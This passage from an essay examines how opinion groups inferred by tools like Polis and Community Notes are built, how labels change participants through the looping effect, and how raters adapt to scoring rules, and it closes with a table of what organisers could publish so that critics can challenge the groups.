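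A statement about night buses could separate the nurses from the commuters, if somebody thinks to submit it. Young's argument therefore does not rule out inferred groups, but it gives organisers a reason to invite people from different social positions before voting begins, because those people know which statements are missing.

### Official categories are constructed too

A defender of inferred groups can reply that declared categories are also human inventions. The US census, for example, did not let people choose more than one race until 2000, so someone with a black father and a white mother could be classified differently before and after the change. Political parties merge and split, and their founders draw boundaries that suit them. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classifications affect the people classified. He thought similar analyses could help explain racial and ethnic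 categories, according to *Making Up People* (2013), a page from the South African research institute STIAS.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks census categories are natural and clusters are artificial. But official categories usually have public definitions, and people can campaign to change them, as multiracial Americans did. The categories also stay the same long enough for people to compare how a government treats each group from year to year. An organiser could give inferred groups some of these advantages by fixing the membership rule, publishing it and accepting objections.

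Enabling the members to act together is harder. Members of a party or a tenants' association can meet, argue and replace their spokesperson, but members of a Polis group generally don't know who the others are, so they cannot authorise anyone to speak for them. An organiser could invite some of them to a meeting and ask whether the published description of the group is right. That would let the group speak for itself, although the people who attend might differ from those who only voted.

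### How a label can change people

Members may also change once they learn about their group. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Hacking calls people "moving targets" because investigations interact with them and change them. In what he named the *looping effect*, a classification changes how people behave, and their new behaviour then changes the classification. Drabek (2010) explains that this distinguishes the social sciences from physics, since a quark cannot learn that physicists call it a quark. A patient who learns that she has a diagnosis of multiple personality disorder can begin to show more of the expected behaviour.

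Polis creates the conditions for looping because one of its stated aims is to show participants where they stand in relation to the opinion groups. Someone who learns that she belongs to group A might read its typical statements and start to vote with it. Or she might notice how much she has in common with group B and become less partisan. Hacking repeated his warning in a British Academy lecture (Hacking, 2007) that there is no reason to expect two cases of this kind to be identical, so his theory does not predict which will happen.

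Gelauff's 119 conversations cannot settle the question either, because the exports do not record what each participant saw. He did find that people took 10.1% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed, after accounting for the statement's length and how controversial it was. The direction was the same in 153 of 155 conversations. People may hesitate because they know their view is unpopular, but it may also take longer to find fault with a statement that most people consider reasonable.

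A convener could test the effect of the map by hiding it from a random half of participants until they finish voting. If those who see it agree more with their own group on later statements than those who don't, the map is strengthening the groups it describes.

### How raters adapt to the bridging rule

Community Notes raters can adapt without knowing their position on the axis, because they know what the system rewards. When Twitter introduced bridging in 2022, it told contributors in a banner that a note now needed support from people who had sometimes disagreed in the past. Bertani and colleagues found that raters' estimated positions became less polarised afterwards. They also examined which contributors approved of each other's notes, a measure that does not depend on the bridging model.

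Bertani and colleagues calculated how cleanly contributors divided into two opposing camps, on a scale where 0 is what random approval and disapproval would produce. After the change, the score fell from 0.740 to 0.649. But the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%, so contributors became more critical of each other while their criticism followed camp lines less closely. The estimated positions also became less polarised among contributors who were active both before and after the change, so newcomers cannot explain the whole result. They acknowledge that other changes at the same time might explain it.

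*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable account of how raters adapt. It studies Rating Impact, a separate rule that Twitter introduced in September 2022. Contributors gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Like the filter that drops unreliable raters, the rule rewards conformity, especially from raters on the smaller side of the axis.

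The study compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the larger side of the axis | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Raters on the smaller side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance from zero on the smaller side | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, among 1,202 continuing raters | 0.792 | 0.525 |

The last row shows that contributors' ratings were less closely related than before to how well a note's position matched their own. The share of ratings that raters on the smaller side gave to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret these results as strategic conformity, in which people hide their disagreement to protect their standing.

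The timing makes it hard to be sure of the cause. Elon Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022, less than four weeks after the cutoff, and the US midterm elections followed on 8 November. Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time. The estimates of the average distance from zero have wide, overlapping margins of error.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that raters gave more negative ratings partly because this was an easy way to build up a Rating Impact score. That can explain little of the increase they found, since their data end on 30 September 2022, the month Twitter introduced the score.

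The two studies concern different rules and mostly different periods, so they do not contradict each other. But they show that a rater's move towards the centre is hard to interpret. The rater may have learned to judge opponents' notes fairly, or may still dislike those notes and have learned not to say so, and either would reduce the measured polarisation. X could distinguish the two by asking a random sample of contributors for confidential ratings that do not affect their scores. If these were more divided than the ordinary ratings, contributors would be hiding real disagreement.

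Once X displays a note, later ratings of it generally don't count in the test of whether a rater agrees with the outcome. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that opposition rises at that point. This is some indirect evidence that the risk of a penalty had held opponents back, though many of them may not have seen the note before it was displayed.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how consistent they are, given their viewpoint, instead of by whether they match the outcome. This would remove the direct reward for conformity, so a rater who regularly dissents could keep full influence. On Community Notes data, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. However, it might give extra influence to the most predictable partisans, because someone who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other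 is also very consistent. A platform would need to check for this.

### What to publish

People cannot challenge an inferred group if they see only a coloured map and a name. An organiser needs to publish enough information for a critic to rebuild the groups, propose different ones and show whether those would change the decision. The example entries below are for an imaginary consultation on city transport.

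| What to publish | Example entry | What a critic could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 140 statements, of which the city wrote 24, with paraphrases marked and reasons given for 31 rejections | Whether four versions of one complaint about parking created a group |
| Exclusions | 212 of 900 participants left out because they cast fewer than seven votes, and no invitations in Turkish or Arabic | Whether the groups describe residents or only the most persistent participants |
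| Permitted range of k | Two to five, so the software could not report a single group | Whether "two camps" is a finding or the lowest number available |
| Rival groupings | Two groups from the final votes and three in the live display, with a different statement in first place | Whether the decision depends on the choice of method |
| Names | "Drivers first", written by a transport official and chosen by 41% of the group's members from three descriptions | Whether members recognise themselves, when guessing would give 33% |

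Marking paraphrases and replacements is worth the effort because Gelauff reports that accounting for this history could change the groups considerably in his first simulations. The organiser should also choose the rival methods in advance, because otherwise it is easy to publish only those whose results agree.

If publishing every vote would expose participants, an independent auditor can run critics' alternative groupings on the full data and publish the results. Critics also need time to respond. If the council votes on the day the report comes out, even complete data will not help people the report has put in the wrong group.
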